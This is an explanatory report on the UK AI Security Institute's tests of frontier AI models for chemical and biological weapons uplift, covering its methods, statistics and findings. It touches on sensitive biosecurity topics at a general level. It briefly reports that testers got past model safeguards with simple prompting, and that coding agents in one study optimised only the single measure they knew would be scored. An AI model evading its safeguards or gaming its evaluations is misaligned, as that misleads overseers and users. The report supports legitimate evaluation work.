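# The UK AI Security Institute's public findings on the chemical and biological capabilities of frontier AI models

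## How the UK government came to test AI models for chemical and biological risk, 2023 to early 2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body, not a regulator, inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced AI systems for abilities that could cause serious harm, and these have included helping with chemical or biological weapons from the start. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a note on AISI's *Fourth progress report*. Its influence comes from early access to companies' models and from staff who know how to measure what those models can do.

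Most of the Institute's work concerns frontier models. The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* defined these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 these were mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text. Under this definition, a frontier model of 2023 no longer counts as one because newer models have surpassed it.

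Throughout its publications on chemistry and biology, AISI uses the term "dual-use" for knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Much of biology is dual-use. Understanding how a disease spreads helps people design vaccines and might also help someone cause an outbreak. In its first technical results, published in May 2024, AISI asked whether models could supply expert-level knowledge of this kind (AISI, 2024).

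Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. If 20 out of 100 beginners complete a task with a search engine and 30 out of 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model can supply many facts and still give no uplift if people can find the same facts just as easily with a search engine.

### From knowledge to a weapon

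Someone who has read about a weapon is a long way from having one. The path has roughly five stages:

1. Information: the facts about dangerous substances and organisms, a good deal of which is already in textbooks and journals.
2. Planning: turning those facts into an ordered piece of work, and changing the plan when a step fails.
3. Materials: getting hold of ingredients and equipment.
4. Laboratory skill: doing the work by hand. Much of this is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and seldom write down.
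5. Delivery: getting the finished agent to its victims. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, bring munitions and devices into their definition of a chemical weapon for this reason.

An attacker has to get through all five stages, so a high score on a test of the first is weak evidence about the fourth. Most of the public argument about AI and weapons is about how much the later stages hold attackers back, and laboratory skill is the contested one. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive,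 and to past efforts to document how to produce viruses. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can do difficult chemistry, but it is less clear how far this applies to work with living organisms.

### What the government claimed around the Bletchley summit

On 26 October 2023, a week before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned that if the world got it wrong, AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". He gave no probability or date. He told the public there was no need to lose sleep, but he said this straight after talking about human extinction and loss of control over a superintelligent AI, so it would be a stretch to read it as a judgement on weapons. He also expressed large hopes for AI in medicine,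 including new dementia treatments and cancer vaccines. That morning he had visited Moorfields Eye Hospital, which was working on a model to diagnose blindness and predict heart attacks from a picture of the eye.

The government released three papers with the speech. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, listed a discussion paper on frontier AI, a security assessment that drew partly on intelligence, and a study of longer-term risks. The strength of the claims differs considerably between the papers.

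The discussion paper covered the science in the most detail, though it carried a disclaimer that it was not a policy position. It said that models could already tailor scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions to a user, and had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. Of the five stages, these abilities cover information, planning and perhaps the beginnings of laboratory skill. The paper nonetheless described the impact of current systems on chemical and biological security as "still limited". It said that significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained, though near-future advances could lower some of them, and that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. The benefits it listed were the training of new scientists, faster research and "tremendous beneficial applications" in the life sciences.

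In its October 2023 paper, the government acknowledged that it was unclear whether frontier models added anything to what people could do with web search, because studies had not yet controlled for it. The government therefore had no sound measurement of uplift, only a plausible worry and some evidence that models had relevant knowledge.

The paper also flagged biological AI tools, the specialised models that scientists use to predict or design proteins. Developers often release these tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply, and a general-purpose model could make the tools easier for others to use.

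The security assessment, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is the easiest of the three to interpret because it defined its probability terms numerically. On its scale, "almost certain" means 95 to 100%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, "likely" 55 to 75% and a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%. The assessment noted under the heading "weapon instruction" that generative AI "can" help violent groups assemble knowledge about physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones, but it gave no probability that anyone would succeed. It said that acquiring components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge would remain barriers, though these had been falling and AI "could" make them fall faster.

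The government used "almost certainly" for two related judgements. The first, which covered threats of every kind, was that AI would let less sophisticated attackers attempt things previously out of their reach. The second was that dependence on physical supply chains would remain an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks up to 2025, and this was the document's most confident forecast about weapons. The government ranked digital threats such as cyber-attacks and fraud as both the most probable and the most damaging over the period. The benefits it described were faster innovation in healthcare, finance and information technology, which disproportionate public anxiety might prevent.

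The third paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) by the Government Office for Science, looked further ahead and described five scenarios for 2030. In one, openly available AI agents have spread widely, and intelligence services begin to notice terrorist groups trying to develop bioweapons with them. The same scenario includes a run of rapid scientific discoveries. The paper stated that its scenarios were not predictions, and it deliberately left out largely benign futures because the purpose was to test policies against difficult conditions.

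At the summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as did the European Union. The signatories were "especially concerned" about risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The declaration does not mention weapons or chemistry, and it does not estimate how likely such harm is. One reason it gives for concern is that people do not fully understand what these models can do. It opens with the benefits of AI, naming health, education, food security, science and clean energy.

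A closed discussion on misuse during the summit's first day produced a blunter assessment. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), GPT-4-class models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out attacks, including designing biological or chemical weapons, and the risk would grow. This is hard to reconcile with the discussion paper from the week before, which treated the comparison with web search as an open question. The summary cites no study. The UK published it as chair of the summit and not as government policy, so it is best read as the view of the discussion's participants.

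### Why the government built its own testers

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that an AI system that got better at modelling biology could escalate biosecurity threats. It also argued that a neutral third party should develop the tests so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework", a phrase Sunak borrowed for his speech. The Taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. In June 2023 the whole department had employed only one researcher with frontier AI experience. By the end of October the Taskforce's chair, Hogarth (2023), reported 11 partner organisations, whose fields included biosecurity.

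At Bletchley, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that the institute was needed because companies tested their own models to no common standard, and no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. It also argued that only governments could run tests on national security matters, because such tests "require access to very sensitive knowledge". Dual-use capabilities, including those in biological and chemical science, came first among the institute's four testing priorities.

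The argument about sensitive knowledge holds for some tests. To check whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, a tester must already know the correct answer, and a government has reasons to keep that answer from private contractors and the public. The argument is weaker for general chemistry and biology, since any competent scientist can write those questions. AISI did not rely on officials alone. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that it had more than 20 partner organisations by February 2024, including FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for scientific research.

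AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate a test, and it publishes only a selection of its results. Outsiders therefore cannot fully verify its findings, a problem similar to the one the government had complained about with companies' own findings. Relying on AISI is an improvement because it has no product to sell, but outsiders still have to trust it.

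### The testing approach of February 2024

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published on 9 February 2024, listed chemical and biological capabilities as one of two priorities under misuse, alongside cyber-attacks. AISI lacked the capacity to test every model, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power used to train them and how widely people would be able to use them. The document also described four kinds of test.

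Automated question sets are the simplest kind of test. Testers put a fixed list of questions to several models and compare the answers. AISI called these tests "broad but shallow". They are easy to repeat, so they are good for measuring change over time. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Judging how good 60% is requires an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions, and AISI gave none for this set. Even with a baseline, a question set involves no hands-on work with materials, so it covers only the information stage and, if the questions ask for procedures, some of the planning stage.

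In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists question a model at length. They follow up on interesting answers, look for errors that a beginner would miss and try to break the model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. They use the question sets to decide what to probe. This method tests more of a model's ability to help with planning, because a specialist can ask what to do when a step goes wrong. But because specialists know which answers to discard and beginners don't, an expert's favourable judgement of a model does not show that a novice could use it. A cyber-security project from before the summit had the same limitation. Specialists at the firm Trail of Bits judged how much models might help a novice attacker, but did not compare their judgements with the performance of people who had no model.

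In this early work, AISI and the company Faculty AI found that users could immediately get past a model's safeguards with basic prompting techniques and obtain help with a dual-use task. More elaborate methods took a couple of hours. This is one reason to test a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards.

Human uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who have existing tools such as internet search. Of the four methods, only this one directly addresses the question the October discussion paper had left open. AISI's evidence was preliminary and mixed. In many instances, web search and models gave users broadly the same level of information, though the models were sometimes faster. For some specific uses, AISI saw models provide coaching and troubleshooting that search could not, which might amount to uplift. Models were also frequently wrong and might leave a novice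 worse off. AISI published no participant numbers or effect sizes with these findings, and cautioned that the material it had shown at the summit was not meant as robust evaluation research.

The stage an uplift study measures depends on what participants do. Having them write a plan measures planning, but measuring laboratory skill requires them to work in a wet lab, where they handle real biological or chemical materials. Wet-lab studies are slow and expensive.

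Agent tests, the last of the four, give a model tools such as a web browser and external databases and let it pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. They can show whether a model completes those steps, while a question set can show only that it knows them. This makes agent tests relevant to the planning stage and to any online searching in the materials stage. In 2023 agents performed poorly on most tasks and often got stuck in loops, as the UK government noted in its discussion paper. AISI did not describe a method for testing the delivery stage.

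AISI wrote that its tests were not comprehensive, that their goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'", and that the companies alone were responsible for release decisions. The first two points have an obvious legal reason and also a sound technical one, which is that tests can provide stronger evidence of danger than of safety. Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but failure shows only that the model failed with those prompts and tools, and better ones often improve the same model's performance.

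By then, Hogarth reported, AISI had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release. It published its first chemistry and biology results in May 2024, from tests it had run in April on models that were already publicly available.

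## The May 2024 test of chemistry and biology knowledge

AISI published the results on 20 May 2024, in the week of an AI summit in Seoul that the UK co-hosted with South Korea. The main finding for chemistry and biology was that several large language models had answered more than 600 specialist questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. AISI tested five models that were already in public use and came from what it described only as major labs. It called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, AISI declined to say publicly which models they were.

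AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model. The published results didn't name the models, so they help readers follow how leading models performed in the spring of 2024 but not judge a particular product. Readers also can't tell whether a newer version has replaced the one AISI tested. A test of one version may reveal little about the safety of the next, because small changes to an AI product can alter its behaviour unpredictably. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, had warned of this in *Safety first?* (2024), three days before the results came out.

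### How the test worked

The test was a question set, the simplest of the four methods AISI had described in February. Specialists wrote the questions, which covered knowledge and skills especially relevant to security, and AISI kept them private. Privacy matters because a model may have seen questions and answers from the web in training, so it could be answering correctly just from memory. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed training a model on the test questions as an easy way to manipulate a result.

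The questions fell into four areas, and the number of human experts differed between them:

| Area | What a good answer required | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic biology | Material common in textbooks and online | Two answered each question |
| Advanced biology | Knowledge of specific biology papers, or laboratory experience | 11 in all, each answering some of the questions |
| Advanced chemistry | Knowledge of specific chemistry papers, or laboratory experience | Three answered each question |
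| Automating biology | Detailed understanding of laboratory robots and of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers | Three answered each question |

The questions resembled requests for help with scientific work. Some were phrased as a beginner might ask them and contained misconceptions that a model had to detect to answer correctly. An invented example is asking which antibiotic will cure a viral infection, when none will. Other questions were phrased as a specialist trying to work faster might ask them, and were hard because they used jargon or covered obscure topics.

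AISI refined the questions by following GPQA, a 2023 benchmark whose title calls it "Google-proof". GPQA is multiple choice, but AISI asked for written answers. These can't be guessed by picking a letter at random, and real users don't supply a list of options. However, a person or an automated grader then has to judge thousands of written answers.

For the expert baseline, AISI used people with PhDs or relevant work experience in chemistry or biology. They knew the question format, could search the web and took up to an hour over each question. This makes the baseline fairly demanding, since specialists could look up a good deal that they didn't remember. But only two or three experts answered each question, so one unusually strong or careless expert could shift the baseline noticeably.

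AISI ran each model through its questions five times and averaged the results. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the score from a single run might have been unusually high or low.

### What the models got right and wrong

The models answered some questions correctly in all four areas and did best on basic biology. Most of the five performed about as well as the human experts, but AISI named two exceptions.

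Yellow was clearly weaker, giving incomplete or partially complete answers more often than the experts and the other models (p < 0.001). If Yellow had really been as good as the experts, a gap at least this large would have appeared less than once in a thousand tests. Green was marginally weaker (p < 0.05, or less than once in twenty). AISI's post does not mention correcting for comparing five models at once, and without a correction Green's result could easily be luck. Red, Purple and Blue showed no clear difference from the experts overall.

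"No clear difference" is a weaker finding than "equal". A test with few experts can miss a real gap in either direction.

Scores varied somewhat between topics. On advanced biology questions that called for research ideas, Purple beat the experts. AISI attributed this to a combination of very specific knowledge and creativity, citing Purple's suggestions of particular versions of CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, for solving biological problems. The result is interesting because producing ideas seems to require more than recall. But AISI picked it out afterwards from many combinations of model and topic, and published no p-value for it. Nobody tried the ideas in a laboratory to see whether they worked.

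The models did worse than the experts on some other topics. When asked to write code for laboratory robots, they sometimes invented the names of functions, the ready-made commands that a program calls. This kind of mistake is easier to notice than a wrong quantity in a written procedure, because a program that calls a nonexistent function will normally stop with an error.

### How far to trust the marks

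AISI ran five models five times each on 600 questions, which produced about 15,000 answers, too many for experts to mark by hand. It therefore used an automated grader, an AI model that marks answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. AISI adjusted the grader to agree more closely with human experts, then checked it on answers not used in the adjustment.

Less than 1% of the time, the grader marked as correct an answer that human graders had judged incorrect, so outright wrong answers did little to inflate the models' scores. But this figure doesn't include partially correct answers that the grader marked as correct, and the grader and the humans disagreed over partially correct answers.

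To measure agreement across all three grades, AISI used a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Simple percentage agreement is misleading because two graders who marked at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa removes that part. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the proportion of answers on which the graders agreed and Pe is the proportion on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

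AISI reported a kappa of 0.52 between the automated grader and humans, and 0.8 between human graders. It did not report the chance agreement, so converting these values into percentage agreement requires an assumption. If two graders each marked 50% of the answers correct, 30% partially correct and 20% incorrect at random, they would agree on 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38% of them.

As an illustration, then, take chance agreement to be 40%. Rearranging the formula gives Po = Pe + κ(1 − Pe):

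- Automated grader and humans: 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.712, or about 71% raw agreement.
- One human and another: 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.88, or 88% raw agreement.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* notes that statisticians define chance agreement in several ways. The choice of definition makes little difference here. If every grade were equally likely, chance agreement would be one third and the two results would be 68% and 87%.

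In this illustration, the grader disagreed with a human on more than a quarter of answers, while two humans disagreed on about an eighth. Medical researchers often attach verbal labels to kappa values. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, uses a scale that labels 0.52 "moderate" and 0.8 "substantial". But it calls these categories arbitrary, so the comparison with human graders is more informative than either label.

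If the grader's mistakes were random, they would make real differences harder to detect, which could explain some of the apparent similarity between models and experts. If the grader was harsher on a certain style of answer, such as short ones, it could have lowered a particular model's ranking. Yellow's poor result is the most vulnerable to this bias, because Yellow lost marks for incomplete answers, where the grader was least reliable. However, the gap was large enough that grading error is unlikely to explain all of it. AISI said it had improved the grader's agreement with humans since the exercise.

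### "PhD-level knowledge" in the press

News reports shortened the finding. In *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*, Landi (2024) wrote in the Independent that several models had shown "similar to PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology". Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* used almost the same words, which suggests that both drew on the government's announcement. City AM's *UK’s AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco* used the phrase "knowledge equivalent to PhD-level chemistry and biology".

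AISI had only compared the marks that models received for written answers to a particular set of questions with the marks of a small group of specialists. Some of those specialists may have qualified through work experience rather than a doctorate. A PhD also involves years of original research, often in a laboratory, which the test did not examine. Journalists' broader reading did have a basis in AISI's own summary, which said that several models "demonstrated expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology".

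The subheading of Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* went further and described the tests as designed to assess whether models "can be used to undermine national security". That fairly described AISI's purpose, but the chemistry and biology questions could not establish whether models can be used that way. The article reprinted AISI's sentence about the 600 questions in full, and Computer Weekly gave AISI's caveats at length, so anyone who read past the headlines could have found the narrower claim.

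### Do good answers mean added risk?

A beginner with a search engine would presumably answer these questions less well than a specialist with one, so a model that answers as well as the specialist arguably gives the beginner something like an expert on call. AISI also found that the models' safeguards were weak against simple attacks, so refusals would not reliably have kept the knowledge from someone with bad intentions.

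But AISI did not test any beginners, with or without a model, so it did not measure uplift. The argument assumes that a beginner would know what to ask, recognise wrong answers and be able to act on what they learned. The questions containing misconceptions are relevant to the first assumption because they tested whether models could correct a confused user, but the test provided no evidence about the other two.

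Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) made this objection in general form in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They wrote that what matters is "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond existing tools such as the internet. They did not discuss the May 2024 test, but their argument applies directly to it.

Two early studies in their review show why it matters to include a comparison group with only the internet. In 2023, researchers gave chatbots to three groups of three or four students without scientific training, to see how much the chatbots would help them plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had no such comparison group. RAND then ran a similar exercise with 45 participants, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans of the groups with a model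 did not score significantly higher.

An OpenAI study of 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not fully report its method or the statistical significance. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with having internet access.

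They also objected that information is only an early step, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials that the later steps require. They knew of no study that had measured how better information from a model affects those later steps. But the smaller the group, the more it would matter if a model enlarged it, and a question set cannot show whether that is happening.

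The evidence that uplift was absent is weaker than the argument about how to look for it. A study of 45 people can easily miss a modest effect. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged the small samples and noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies. Peppin and several colleagues worked for the AI companies Cohere or Mistral, which have a commercial interest in how governments regulate models. They called it "irresponsible" to dismiss the danger as imaginary, and described biological harm from AI as a future risk rather than an immediate threat.

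Their reading of the evidence is also out of date, because models have improved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later found that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts in some areas of chemistry and biology. The logical point still holds, because a much higher score on a knowledge test is stronger evidence of knowledge but doesn't show what a beginner could do with it.

AISI had said in February that it would use question sets to decide what to investigate next. On that view, the May results justified harder tests but were a poor basis for estimating the chance of an attack.

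### AISI's caveats and next steps

AISI wrote that the chemistry and biology tests "were focused on knowledge retrieval", that the published results were a subset, and that they gave only a snapshot of what models could do. It added that people might use models in ways its testers had not anticipated, causing harms the tests could not capture. As in February, AISI declined to certify any model as safe.

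In the progress report it released with the results, AISI compared many current concerns to "a more advanced, uncensored version of search". It expected the kind of risk to change if AI agents improved, because an agent might help someone carry out actions as well as tell them facts.

AISI planned to move from testing recall to testing longer scientific planning and execution. It was building chemistry and biology tasks modelled on its cyber-security challenges, in which a model must work through several steps to find a hidden piece of text. AISI was also working with government experts to directly assess the capabilities that mattered most to national security, and setting up an outside panel to review future publications.

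AISI had already begun human uplift studies as randomised controlled trials. In these trials, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI model. Random assignment spreads prior knowledge and talent roughly evenly between the groups, so if the people with the model do clearly better, the model is the likely reason. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* later described the participants in its uplift studies as "representative users", such as novices.

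## Tests of laboratory help, late 2024 to October 2026

Human uplift studies take too long to run on every new model, so in late 2024 AISI published a faster substitute. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, described a test in which one model writes a protocol (step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure) and other models grade it.

### How AISI grades a protocol

In their worked example, the task is to describe a way to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants through pollen. A good answer is about ten times as long as an answer in AISI's question sets and would take a human expert several hours to write.

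Specialists write a rubric for each task, with scores from 0 to 10. The automated grader works up from the lowest level and stops at the first requirement the protocol fails, so a protocol must meet the requirements of every level up to its score. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail in the laboratory. AISI calls anything at 5 or above "feasible", and a 10 means the protocol would almost certainly work. The grader marks each protocol ten times, and AISI takes the median.

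Ending the scoring at the first failure is harsh but realistic, since one missing step can ruin an experiment. However, it doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the protocol, so AISI also awards partial credit for each correct element, wherever it appears.

On the petunia task, the grader judged 86% of the protocols from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then marked a small sample of the "feasible" protocols and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. Often the model had proposed a generic carrier for the new gene where the rubric required a named one. The experts applied the rubric strictly rather than using their own judgement, so some of these protocols might still have worked. Even so, 86% is probably too high, though it's impossible to say by how much because Pencharz and colleagues did not report how many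 protocols fell below 5.

They also acknowledged that the grader could not check facts, sometimes gave credit for things the protocol didn't contain, and marked down valid approaches that the rubric's writers had not thought of. They had no expert baseline yet, and doubted whether a written test could stand in for laboratory work, where people have to find out why an experiment failed and try again.

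AISI later checked selected protocols in a wet lab and reported that they were feasible. This is much better evidence than a grader's opinion, but AISI did not say how many protocols it checked, how many failed, or whether it tried any low-scoring ones. Without all three, readers can't tell how well a score of 5 separates working protocols from failing ones.

### Models against experts in December 2025

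AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of research on more than 30 models. As in May 2024, it did not name the models behind its chemistry and biology results.

| Skill | Expert baseline | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | About 60% above the experts |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | A smaller lead than in biology, but rising quickly |
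| Writing protocols | No figure published | Ahead of experts; first feasible protocols in late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting experiments | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Up to almost 90% above the experts |
| Advice based on images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Overtook the experts in mid-2025 |
| Plasmid design | No figure published | Could find the parts but not reliably finish a design |

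The percentages in the last column are relative to the experts' scores. In biology the experts scored 38%, so the best model, at 60% above them, scored 0.38 × 1.6 = 0.608, or about 61%, and still lost nearly two-fifths of the marks. AISI put models at 0.4 below the experts in 2022, which confirms this reading, because subtracting 40 percentage points from 38% would give a negative score. On biology troubleshooting, by the same calculation, a lead of almost 90% means a score of a little over 80%.

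AISI used different questions from those in the May 2024 test, so these results don't measure progress since then. The newer biology and chemistry sets each have more than 280 open-ended questions and their own expert baseline. Comparisons within these newer sets are more reliable. On the biology set, models first beat the experts at the start of 2024 and kept improving.

The troubleshooting results are the most relevant to the laboratory stage. Experiments constantly go wrong, and much of what people learn through practice is how to tell why. AISI first saw a model outperform experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by December 2025 every frontier model it tested did so. The image questions were closer to laboratory work, since each paired a picture with a question worded as a novice might ask it, for example about contamination or the reading on an instrument. Until 2025 the models'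 advice on these questions was far worse than a PhD student's. In both tests, though, someone had already noticed the problem and put it into a question, which a real beginner may fail to do.

Plasmid design was the clearest remaining weakness. Plasmids are circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, and designing one on a computer means finding the right sequences and joining them in the right order. Models with web search and other tools could retrieve sequences from online databases even when the instructions did not list them, but then made mistakes such as joining them in the wrong order. AISI still thought AI assistance might cut the work from weeks to days. That seems plausible for a specialist who can spot a bad design, but much less so for a novice.

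### What 4.7 times the odds means

In an uplift study described in the report, non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery, the laboratory process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The whole interval is well above 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

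Odds are not the same as probability. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. AISI did not publish the internet group's success rate, so suppose for illustration that it was 20%:

- The odds with the internet alone are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
- The odds with a model are 0.25 × 4.7 = 1.175.
- The probability with a model is 1.175 / (1 + 1.175) = 0.54, or 54%.

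The chance of success rises from 20% to 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. The ends of the confidence interval would give 41% and 66%. The multiplier also depends heavily on the starting point:

| Chance with the internet alone (assumed) | Chance with a model | Ratio of the two chances |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. AISI's figure of 4.7 is an odds ratio, so that wording is close to right only if very few people succeeded without a model. The article also said that AISI had tested the capability in a wet lab. AISI described checking selected AI-generated protocols there, but the 4.7 figure covers only the protocols participants wrote, which they did not have to make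 work.

Even under the cautious assumptions, the effect is large and more relevant than any score a model achieves alone. It is strong evidence that models help untrained people with the planning stage.

### Novices in the laboratory

AISI published only two sentences on laboratory skill itself. It said that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no participant numbers, success rates or results for a group without a model. Heavier use may not have caused the success, since determined people might both ask more questions and do better experiments.

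Active Site, an American research organisation, gave a much fuller account two months later in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) were switched off. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a lesson in using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

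The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial is good evidence against a very large effect but little evidence for or against a modest one.

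The finer measures favoured the models slightly:

- In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant.
- More people in the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
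- Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial because the planned analyses included so few successes. It gives a probability of about 86% that the true ratio is above 1, so a modest benefit is likely, but there may be none. The 1.4 is a ratio of probabilities, so the fair comparison is with a figure like the 2.7 in the example above, not with AISI's 4.7.

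The trial is consistent with AISI's claim. Novices with models succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but so did novices without them, so the claim means little without a comparison group. The evidence on heavier use gives AISI less support. Within the model group, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* noted that many experts had predicted a larger effect.

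Tests on computers produced very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. Only ten people did the written questions, and 47 did the longer programming tasks. Accuracy also appears to have been low in both groups. The critical blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts it at about 5% without models and 17% with them. Those rounded figures don't quite reproduce the 4.16, but if they are roughly right, novices with models still got most answers wrong.

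Part of the reason for the gap is that a participant can succeed at a written task by passing on what the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In a laboratory, people who have the answer must still find the right materials, handle them properly and repeat the work over days.

Poor manual skill doesn't fully explain the novices' difficulties, however. In the Active Site trial, models gave the clearest help with cell culture, which depends heavily on manual technique. Participants had more trouble assembling DNA, which required correct sequences and ingredients, and the models often supplied wrong ones. This lends some support to Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge as a barrier. Better models could therefore remove one of the obstacles the novices faced.

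Both studies used models from mid-2025 that have since been replaced, so their results may understate what a novice could do now. AISI's list of its posts showed no newer wet-lab result as of late October 2026. Its latest work in chemistry and biology was a pair of studies on specialised biological AI tools, published on 26 October 2026.

### Can coding agents rebuild biological AI tools?

Some developers of biological AI tools publish a paper but withhold the code and trained model, for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. This protection works only if the tool is hard to rebuild. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether AI agents that write software could rebuild such tools.

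The researchers used four agents, built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Each agent had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, no internet access, the training data, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. It made three attempts with the abstract and three with the full text. The researchers defined a rebuilt tool's fidelity as its score on one chosen measure, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

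| Tool | What it does | Agents' average fidelity with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed closed-source tool | Proposes new molecules | 99% to 101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Proposes a sequence for a protein of a given shape | 77% to 110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 (one function only) | Generates new protein shapes | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

A fidelity above 100% does not mean an agent improved on the original, because the agents concentrated on the one measure they knew the researchers would score. For the closed-source tool, that measure was whether the outputs were chemically valid molecules. This is easy to satisfy and doesn't show that the molecules would be useful.

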